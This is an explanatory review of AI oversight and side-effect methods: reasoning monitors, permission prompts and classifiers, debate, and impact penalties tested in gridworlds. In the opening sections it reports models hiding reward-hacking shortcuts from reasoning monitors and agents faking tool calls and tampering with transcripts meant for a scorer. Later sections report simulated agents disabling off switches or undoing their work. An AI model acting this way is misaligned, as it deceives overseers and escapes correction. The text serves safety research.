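Showing evaluators more, including the reasoning a model writes before it answers, can help them judge it, but this can backfire if training also rewards or punishes the reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

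The 61% refers to how often words connected with such shortcuts appeared, according to the passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs are a fair count, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who monitored the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

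The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Developers can create similar pressure without meaning to punish anything. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with the common penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour still learned to exploit flaws in their tests, but their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

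A record of an agent's actions is harder to fake than its reasoning if the agent cannot write to the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls.

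### Approving one command at a time

A coding agent can instead ask for permission before each risky command. The 93% approval rate that Ji and colleagues cited comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which attributes inattentive approval to "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of plans, however.

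An experiment in the August article is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, which could simply reflect that most commands are harmless. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic's research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but they also knew somebody was evaluating them.

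Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to block each command. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment, and Anthropic used that result to justify making auto mode the default. But those commands were obviously dangerous. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 risky actions that Claude had actually attempted inside the company.

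The classifier sees less than the user does. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. Performance fell when the classifier could read them, possibly because the agent's account of its actions influenced the decision. So a judge may do better with less information if the agent wrote the missing part. However, without the results, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name of a job in a real list or made it up.

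In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly authorise overwriting a project's shared history. Even a careful person who approved a command to delete an old mirror folder would not have learned from the command that the folder contained links to live files.

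### Paying an opponent to mention it

*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a different way to get missing facts to a judge. Two AIs argue for different answers in short alternating statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each wins by pointing out what the other got wrong or left out. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

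In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two players who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could forge a pixel, so the dishonest player could mislead the judge only by choosing which true facts to show. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the players.

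Language models have since produced similar results in reading tests. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, from 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the text, and a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the correct answer from two options 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. For language model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

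How much debate helps a judge depends on whether the judge lacks information or reasoning ability. Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared debate with other methods in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat having a single AI argue for an answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate did better when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information and the judge was a weaker reasoner than the debaters.

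This is encouraging for problems of omission, although reading tests are very different from agents' logs. In the CUDA example, a second AI could tell the judge that the first had suppressed its errors and point to the command that did so. It would need a command record that the first AI could not alter. It would also need a reason to report the suppression. Two copies of a model that had learned to prefer logs without errors might not have one unless they had a stronger preference for winning the debate.

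## Penalising change measured against a baseline

Debate and inspection help people notice what an incomplete goal has damaged. Another approach is to keep the agent from changing things that nobody asked it to change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2 shows why this should work. Suppose an agent can keep every attribute that its proxy objective omits at its starting value, and the proxy scores each state by putting those starting values into the principal's own utility function. While it does so, the proxy score equals the true utility in every state the agent can reach, so any gain on the proxy is a real gain.

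In the recommender with four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100, requiring the agent to leave diversity and well-being unchanged prevents losses but also rules out some worthwhile exchanges. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 5, almost half the capacity is free. The agent can raise revenue and engagement to 5 each, which lifts utility from 12 to 20, and then has to stop. But if diversity and well-being start at 7, as they did before, no capacity is free. The agent can do nothing, and utility stays at 16, although trading some diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement would have raised it to 20.

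This requirement is also hard to meet, because the agent has to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. If designers had the list, they could put it in the goal. Researchers have therefore tried discouraging changes to the world as a whole instead, hoping that this protects whatever people care about.

### Reward minus a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

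r(s, a) − β × d(s⁺; s′).

Here r is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and s⁺ is the state that follows. The baseline s′ is the state used for comparison, d is the distance between s⁺ and s′, and β sets how much that distance matters. The subtracted term is an impact measure, which represents how much the agent has changed the world.

The robot that broke a vase to save two seconds gained only two points, so any penalty above 2 for the broken vase would make it take the detour. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid the omelette however much the owner wanted it. With a penalty of 5 for each kind of breakage and a reward of 50 for the omelette (both numbers are invented), the agent breaks the eggs and walks round the vase. But the penalty doesn't depend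 on which breakage the owner minds, so the robot would still break the vase if the direct route gained it six points instead of two.

### A world in which nobody switched the agent on

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes this kind of penalty for very powerful systems. The agent maximises U = u − μR, where u is its assigned goal, R is its impact and μ is the weight on R. The baseline is a world in which the agent never ran. In the paper's example, the signal that switches the agent on travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The agent compares what it expects if the signal gets through (X) with what it would expect if the gas blocked the signal (¬X).

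No two such worlds would match atom for atom, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe each one by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that an agent could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. If V is one combination of values, a simple version of the penalty is the largest difference in probability over all combinations:

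R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

Using probabilities avoids penalising the agent for accidents that nobody could have predicted, such as a breakfast that happens to change one voter's mind in a very close election. But in this version, R can be tiny even when the world is completely different. If a million equally likely combinations become impossible and a million others replace them, no single probability changes by more than one in a million. Adding up the differences would fix this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the formula.

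Choosing μ is harder. The obvious method is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Suppose a useful plan scores 0.5 on the goal with an impact of 0.05, and a dangerous plan scores 1 with an impact of 0.9. The agent picks the useful plan whenever μ is between about 0.59 and 10, a wide safe range. Now suppose people notice and discuss anything the agent does, which raises the useful plan's impact to 0.5. As μ falls, the agent switches directly from doing nothing to the dangerous plan at about 1.11, and no weight makes it choose the useful one. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the safe range may be too narrow to find or may not exist.

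They also look for ways to allow a chosen benefit. In one example, two agents aim a laser at an approaching asteroid by supplying one coordinate each. Each agent cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser would miss even if the agent's coordinate were correct, so supplying it would change very little. Both therefore supply correct coordinates, and together they deflect the asteroid. The arrangement fails if the agents can see each other working. Six years later, *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

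### Which world to compare with

The starting state is the simplest baseline, and it works when only the agent causes change. Krakovna and colleagues show how it can fail otherwise in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalised for that loss takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

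The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. A different problem arises with a second belt, which carries a vase that will break at the end unless the agent takes it off, for which it earns 50 points. Without the agent the vase would now be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the penalty is one point per step for 15 steps, the agent scores 35 by leaving the vase safe and 48 by putting it back on the belt after two steps. Krakovna and colleagues call it offsetting when the agent collects the reward for saving the vase and then puts it back to break.

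With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares the actual state at each step with the state that would have resulted if it had taken the same earlier actions but done nothing at that step. It is penalised once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, the vase is off the belt in both states, so putting it back would not reduce the penalty.

The comparison also has to include later effects, because a vase is still intact when the agent puts it on the belt. To catch the delayed breakage, Krakovna and colleagues run both states forward with the agent idle and compare them at every later step, giving less weight to the distant future.

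Even so, someone has to decide what counts as doing nothing. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, and the crash spills any coffee in the car. An agent driving the car therefore gets no penalty for spilling the coffee. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but a designer has to know about driving to choose it.

### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

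The distance d needs a definition as well. Krakovna and colleagues start with the reachability of a state y from a state x,

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average, and the maximum is over all the ways it could behave. The discount γ is at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state nine steps away has a reachability of 0.99⁹, or about 0.914, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, only the chance of ever getting there counts.

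Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

d(s⁺; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s⁺; y), 0).

The sum runs over every state y, and |S| is the number of states. The maximum with 0 means that only losses count, so an agent cannot make up for one lost state by gaining another.

An agent is in a walled room three squares deep and four wide, with a box in the middle row, second from the left. The agent can push the box but not pull it. The box can be on any of the 12 squares and the agent on any of the other 11, which makes 132 states. The agent can reach all of them from the starting state.

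| Where the agent pushes the box | Box positions still in reach | Penalty when γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One square to the right | 12 | 0 |
| Down against the bottom wall | 4 | 8/12 ≈ 0.67 |
| Down, then left into the corner | 1 | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 |

When the box is against the wall, the agent cannot get between the two, so it can only slide the box along the wall. If the box is in the corner, the agent cannot move it at all. With a discount of 0.99, the push to the right also has a small penalty, because restoring the exact starting position takes nine moves, which lowers the reachability of that one state from 1 to 0.914.

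A simpler measure, unreachability, is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state alone. With no discount, it gives the wall and the corner the same penalty of 1, because neither allows a return to the start. Once an agent has broken one vase, it can break a hundred more without adding to the penalty.

Relative reachability corrects this only partly. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, which has four possible states. Breaking one vase makes two of those states unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking the other makes one more state unreachable and raises the total to 3/4. In general, breaking k vases carries a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from people, but that brings back the question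 of what people care about.

### What happened in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations on the two conveyor belts and on a third small world where a box blocks the way to the goal. Taking the shortest route means pushing the box into a corner, while taking a slightly longer one means pushing it aside. They ran each variant 20 times. In the table, "losses only" is the formula above, while "all changes" also penalises gains in reachability.

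| Baseline | Distance | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Unreachability, discounted | Yes | No | No |
| Inaction | Unreachability, undiscounted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, discounted | Yes | No | Yes |
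| Inaction | Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unreachability passes the sushi test only because the starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and cannot influence the choice. It fails the box test because the passage is narrow. After pushing the box aside, the agent can push it back but ends up on the wrong side of it, so both routes receive the full penalty. Attainable utility, a related measure based on how well the agent could pursue other goals, gave much the same results as relative reachability.

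On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world, 0.98 in the vase world and 0 in the box world. So the sushi and vase worlds mainly tested whether a penalty would introduce new harm, and only the box world tested whether it would prevent harm. For each variant, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that gave the best true performance. This made the comparison fair, but a designer who could measure true performance would have much less need for a penalty.

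A fourth world included an off switch that the agent could disable. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability counted only losses, but not when it counted all changes. This is probably because an agent that nobody can switch off keeps more states within reach, and the losses-only version ignores such gains. That version was the only inaction variant that passed the other three tests. Krakovna and colleagues had no results here for their stepwise version, because their method for running the world forward did not work in this environment.

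All these worlds are tiny, and nobody can do the exact calculation for an office or a computer. It compares every state with every other, which is more than 17,000 pairs even for the room with 132 states, and it needs a simulator to produce the baseline.

### Labels for actions that are hard to undo

Developers of current agents apply the idea more crudely, by labelling each tool according to whether its effects are reversible. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets tool developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to outside systems. The standard's maintainers write on their blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), that an agent's software should treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. They add that the labels are only hints, since a dishonest developer can mark a tool that deletes files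 as read-only.

A yes-or-no label has the same weakness as unreachability, because deleting one temporary file and deleting a customer database both count as destructive. Many tools also have no label, including 58.8% of the 2,766 that *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted on randomly chosen servers. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, surveyed 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that the labels are widely used but too coarse for reliable recovery. In one of their examples, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. It cancels the hotel when it notices the total, but the flight turns out to be non-refundable. The agent could not have learned which booking it could undo from a label saying only that bookings change something.

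Labels also have no effect if the software ignores them. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source applications and toolkits that run agents. By default, 32 had no approval step for ordinary tool calls, and in 39 a destructive label changed nothing. When destructive tools were paired with the 25 applications in the sample, the call could run without enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs.

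If every application asked for approval unless a label marked the tool as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. But among tools that only looked destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to approve the call would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so some of the added protection would probably be lost.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a five-level scale, from tool calls that change nothing to those with effects nobody can take back, such as a message that outsiders have received. They rated 536 tools, and their ratings disagreed with the standard labels for 118 of the 481 tools where the two could be compared. Their ratings are also uncertain, since a reviewer working with an AI assistant gave the same rating for only 75 of 148 tools.

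The experiments also reproduce the problem with the starting-state baseline. An agent edits a file, and a colleague later changes another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy completely undoes the agent's edit but also erases the colleague's work. A procedure that merged the versions kept the colleague's changes when they were in a separate paragraph, and did not proceed when the two edits overlapped.

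### Guards that look for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks whether each tool call can be undone before allowing it. A person first writes down how to reverse each tool's effects. When the agent proposes a call, the guard assembles a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores the sequence by its weakest step. An exact reversal scores up to 1, a partial one such as a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The guard blocks any call that scores below 0.8. For example, if the person is fully confident that a booking can be cancelled but rates the cancellation fee as a loss of 0.3, the score is 0.7 and the guard blocks the booking.

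Kang and colleagues tested the guard with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. On the airline tasks, it raised the average scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1 but lowered the scores of the two strongest, in one case from 0.66 to 0.54. Scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Strong models may make fewer mistakes for the guard to catch, so that it mostly blocks bookings the customer wanted, but the experiment did not establish this. The guard is a strict rule that doesn't weigh benefits, so it can forbid an action even when the benefits outweigh the harm. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the guard prevented.

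This kind of guard depends on whoever wrote the labels getting them right. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that manages an agent's tool calls like database transactions. With correct labels, it let no irreversible action escape in 200 trials. When the researchers labelled effects with the wrong type, 17 escaped.

### Teaching the model what its tools do

The model itself could learn to be careful with irreversible actions. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tried this in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* with Qwen3-4B, a language model small enough to run on a single graphics card. They built a simulated office where each tool is one of four types. A pure tool only calculates, a read tool looks something up, a write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Sending an email counts as destructive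 because the recipients may read it before anyone can recall it. A program checked whether the model asked the user before each destructive call, avoided repeating changes and read the current state before altering it.

Kovalenko and Redchych then trained the model on correct examples.

| Test | Tasks completed before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar office tasks | 53 | 99 |
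| Office tasks with new types of request and irrelevant tools | 52 | 81 |
| Online shopping with unfamiliar tools | 74 | 83 |

On the harder office tasks, violations of the three rules fell from 0.15 to 0.003 per task. But in the shopping test, the untrained model made 7 destructive calls without confirmation in 547 tasks, while two trained versions made 24 and 37. The trained versions often paid for an item without asking, and their success on purchases fell from 75% to between 21% and 39%, even though the overall success rate rose. Unconfirmed calls also rose after training in three other small models, from 1 to 45, 2 to 6 and 2 to 39.

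The models had never seen the effect types, which only the checking program used. They seem to have learned to ask before using particular office tools, but not that the same caution applies to any tool that spends money. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this explanation by writing the effects into the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names during training. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance.

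## Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

A broken vase matters mainly because nobody can put flowers in it any more. Relative reachability captures some of this by counting the states an agent can still reach, but it counts every possible state, including the many that don't matter to anyone. Attainable utility preservation replaces the count with a short list of auxiliary goals, which the agent is not pursuing, and penalizes the agent whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them.

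In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) developed the method for designers who expect to get a goal wrong at first and correct it later. A correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked the equipment it would need, so the robot has to stay able to pursue the correct goal before anyone knows what that goal is. The method relies on different goals often requiring the same conditions. Spilt paint, for example, gets in the way of many tasks that need a clean floor, so a robot that stays able to do a few of them will probably stay able to do the rest.

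### Calculating the penalty

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's total reward for an action is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the reward for the assigned task, and λ is the weight on the penalty. The first sum adds up the sizes of the changes in the auxiliary goals, whether they are gains or losses. The second sum is a scale, without which doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty for the same action.

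Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1.0 for taking a short route that breaks a vase and 0.9 for a longer route that doesn't. It has two auxiliary goals, stacking boxes and arranging flowers, which are worth 0.8 and 0.6 after doing nothing. Breaking the vase leaves the value of stacking boxes at 0.8 but reduces the value of arranging flowers to 0. The penalty for the short route is λ × 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43λ, and the longer route has no penalty. The robot takes the longer route if 0.9 is more than 1 − 0.43λ, or when λ exceeds about 0.23.

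If both auxiliary goals had been about boxes, breaking the vase would not have changed the robot's ability to achieve either one. The penalty would have been zero, and the robot would have broken the vase no matter how heavily the penalty was weighted.

### Why gains count too

Penalising an agent for becoming better at pursuing auxiliary goals can discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Designers must be able to stop an agent before they can correct it. Suppose a robot predicts that people are about to switch it off, and hides. It can now pursue every auxiliary goal better than if it had done nothing, because a robot that is off can't pursue any. A penalty on absolute change would therefore be large, while a penalty on losses alone would be zero.

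Turner's first post on the idea, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, distinguishes actions that use up opportunities, such as breaking a vase, from actions that increase what an agent can attain, such as gaining money or control. The penalty applies to both because it uses the absolute value of the change in what the agent can attain.

The penalty on gains in power measures only what the agent itself could do, so the agent might avoid it by building a second agent, or persuading a person, to gain the power instead. Naiff and Goel report that this works if the helper acts outside the agent's control and building it carries little penalty. Using a helper does not let the agent avoid a penalty on its own losses.

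### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids. In one, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent has to reach a square without pushing a crate into a corner. In the others, it must avoid bumping into a person, let people switch it off even though it then can't finish its task, leave a vase safe after rescuing it from a conveyor belt, and let a pallet through to someone waiting for it. Completing a task earned 1 point, and causing the side effect subtracted 2 from a score the agent never saw. There were normally 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1.

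| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Full method | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Full method without a world model | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Compared with the starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
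| Compared with never having acted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The agent without a world model fails the off-switch test because doing nothing for one step hardly matters when it can still disable the switch afterward. If an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with each later step worth 0.4% less than the one before, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points in total and waiting one step is worth 249, so the penalty before scaling is only 1. The full method avoids this by simulating several idle steps, enough for the shutdown to happen, so the penalty reflects the loss of nearly all those points. But this requires a model that predicts the world correctly, and the agents in the test had a perfect one.

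Relative reachability does worse than the full method, but Turner and colleagues expect that it would also pass all five tests if it used absolute changes and a fresh comparison at each step. The tests are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for the use of auxiliary goals.

In the crate world, preserving the agent's ability to pursue five random goals was enough to avoid side effects. If an agent's ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to its ability to pursue another, designers would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble avoiding side effects. However, the grid is so small that a crate stuck in a corner removes a large share of its states, which affects the agent's ability to pursue almost any goal that rewards states at random. A larger world would be a harder test because a stuck crate would remove a smaller share of the states.

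### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) provides such a world. The world has billions of possible states and is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid comes alive, dies or stays the same depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. SafeLife adds an agent that can move and create or destroy cells. No cell next to the agent comes alive or dies by itself, so the agent can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it.

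Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, rewarded agents for making grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The levels also contained green cells, which did not affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how much the final positions of the green cells differed from what they would have been without the agent.

Random rewards for billions of states would take too long to learn, so the researchers generated one auxiliary goal automatically. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal from different situations, then 3.9 million more learning the real task with the penalty. For comparison, an ordinary agent trained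 on the task reward alone.

| Task | Reward compared with the ordinary agent | Side effects compared with the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | Higher | 28% |
| Make grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Make grey cells while yellow ones keep appearing | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | Similar | About 75% |

A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation in two of the tasks where little moved by itself. But it also reduced the reward, and when yellow cells kept appearing, the agent trained with it usually earned no reward. Attainable utility preservation lets an agent move a crate and put it back with little penalty. If the agent can get from the state after acting to the state after doing nothing in at most two steps, and back again in at most two, the value of an auxiliary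 goal with rewards from 0 to 1 differs by at most 1.97 between those states. The maximum possible value is 33.3 at SafeLife's discount rate.

The exact percentages are less certain than the general result. The researchers tuned their settings on the first task and tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. A separate experiment with the same task and settings but different random levels left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but even the worst version of the method did better than the ordinary agent.

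One auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more goals had helped in the small grids. They suspect destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve at once, so almost any single goal will reflect the damage, but they did not establish why extra goals made results worse. However, the choice of goal seems to matter. When they replaced the learned number with a random formula applied to a blurred image, side effects fell by 48% in the task with yellow cells but only slightly in the others.

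### Rewarding readiness for the next task

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) justify a similar method by noting that someone may later ask the agent to do another task in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase, for example, can't fill it with flowers. They therefore add a reward for staying able to do future tasks that the agent doesn't yet know.

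Each possible future task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. If the agent would need N steps to reach it, the task is worth γᴺ, where γ is slightly less than 1. The extra reward is the average value of all the tasks, multiplied by a weight β. The agent receives all of it when the current task ends and a fraction 1 − γ of it at each earlier step, as if each step had that chance of being the last.

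This gives the agent a reason to interfere. If a customer is about to eat a dish of sushi, taking it away keeps every future task involving sushi possible. Krakovna and colleagues use a world of two states to show how general the problem is. In this world, doing nothing leads from the first state to the second, and there is no way back. With γ at 0.99, the agent will prevent the change unless the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to be the next goal.

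To remove this incentive, they imagine a second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents attempt the future task, and whichever finishes first waits for the other. If the real agent needs N steps and the second agent needs N′, the task is worth γ to the power of the larger number. Suppose the second agent could put flowers in the vase in 10 steps. The task is worth 0.904 to the real agent if it needs 10 steps or fewer, 0.818 if it needs 20, and 0 if it has broken the vase. A task involving sushi is worth 0 whatever the real agent does, because under the baseline policy the customer has eaten it. They prove that, in a world without chance events, the agent can never increase its total extra reward by departing from the baseline policy.

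They tested the method on tasks involving the sushi, a vase and a box that could get stuck, and on two puzzles in which an agent collects coins among boxes. The table gives the average number of times per attempt that agents took the sushi, broke the vase or got a box stuck.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
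| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, estimated, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, estimated, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for being able to return to the starting state is useless in the coin puzzles, because collected coins disappear permanently. The exact version of the future-tasks method ran out of memory with three coins. The estimated version, which used a small neural network, prevented about two thirds of the side effects in that puzzle.

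Comparing with the start rather than the previous step also gives an agent a reason to prevent later harm from its own earlier actions. For example, an agent leaves a house to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With a fresh comparison at each step, the agent is penalized once, for opening the door. After that, the vase would break anyway if the agent did nothing, so it has no reason to close the door. But comparing with the start may also lead an agent to undo the useful results of its work, as when it puts a rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding the finished state to prevent this. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

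Treating every state as an equally likely goal is convenient but unrealistic, because a robot in a workshop, for example, will face only certain kinds of request. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) uses a known set of tasks to estimate how much effort a robot's present choices will add to later tasks. In one example, a robot clears a white block out of the way by putting it on the blue area, then has to move it again when the next task needs that space. A robot that considers future tasks puts the block on the white area from the start, which takes slightly more effort at first.

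### Choosing the weight

All these methods need a penalty weight, and the range that works can be narrow. In SafeLife, a final weight of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving. In the small grids, reaching the goal ended the attempt, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the weight, λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

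Armstrong and Levinstein warned that as a designer lowers the weight, an agent may go straight from doing nothing to a harmful plan. Lindner and colleagues point out that even if a safe weight exists, a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may skip it. Naiff and Goel add that designers may not notice they have lowered the weight too far, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designers do not. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) reuse the penalty in a method for overseeing language models and say that the original offers no principled way to choose the weight.

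Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight at which the agent still completed its task. A designer can follow this rule without being able to recognise side effects. It fails if every plan that completes the task, at any weight, is harmful.

### Which changes count

Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the AI would shut down the plant if the weight were high and still release the poison if it were low. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a way to do so at no cost.

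Auxiliary goals can distinguish poison from oxygen, but only if someone chooses goals that poison would affect. Krakovna's main doubt, raised in a 2019 online discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, was that random goals may not work outside a grid. She wrote that random goals in the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Another participant suspected that choosing the right features would take so much human input that designers could teach the agent what people value instead and do without the penalty.

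Krakovna answered her own doubt by arguing that an impact measure can depend on human values, as long as specifying it is easier than specifying all of them. Naiff and Goel give some reasons to think it is easier. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good will still agree that it is a large change. Designers can also err on the side of overestimating impact, since that only makes the agent less useful. And a change in a feature nobody values can still be a warning, because if the moon disappeared, for example, much else would change too.

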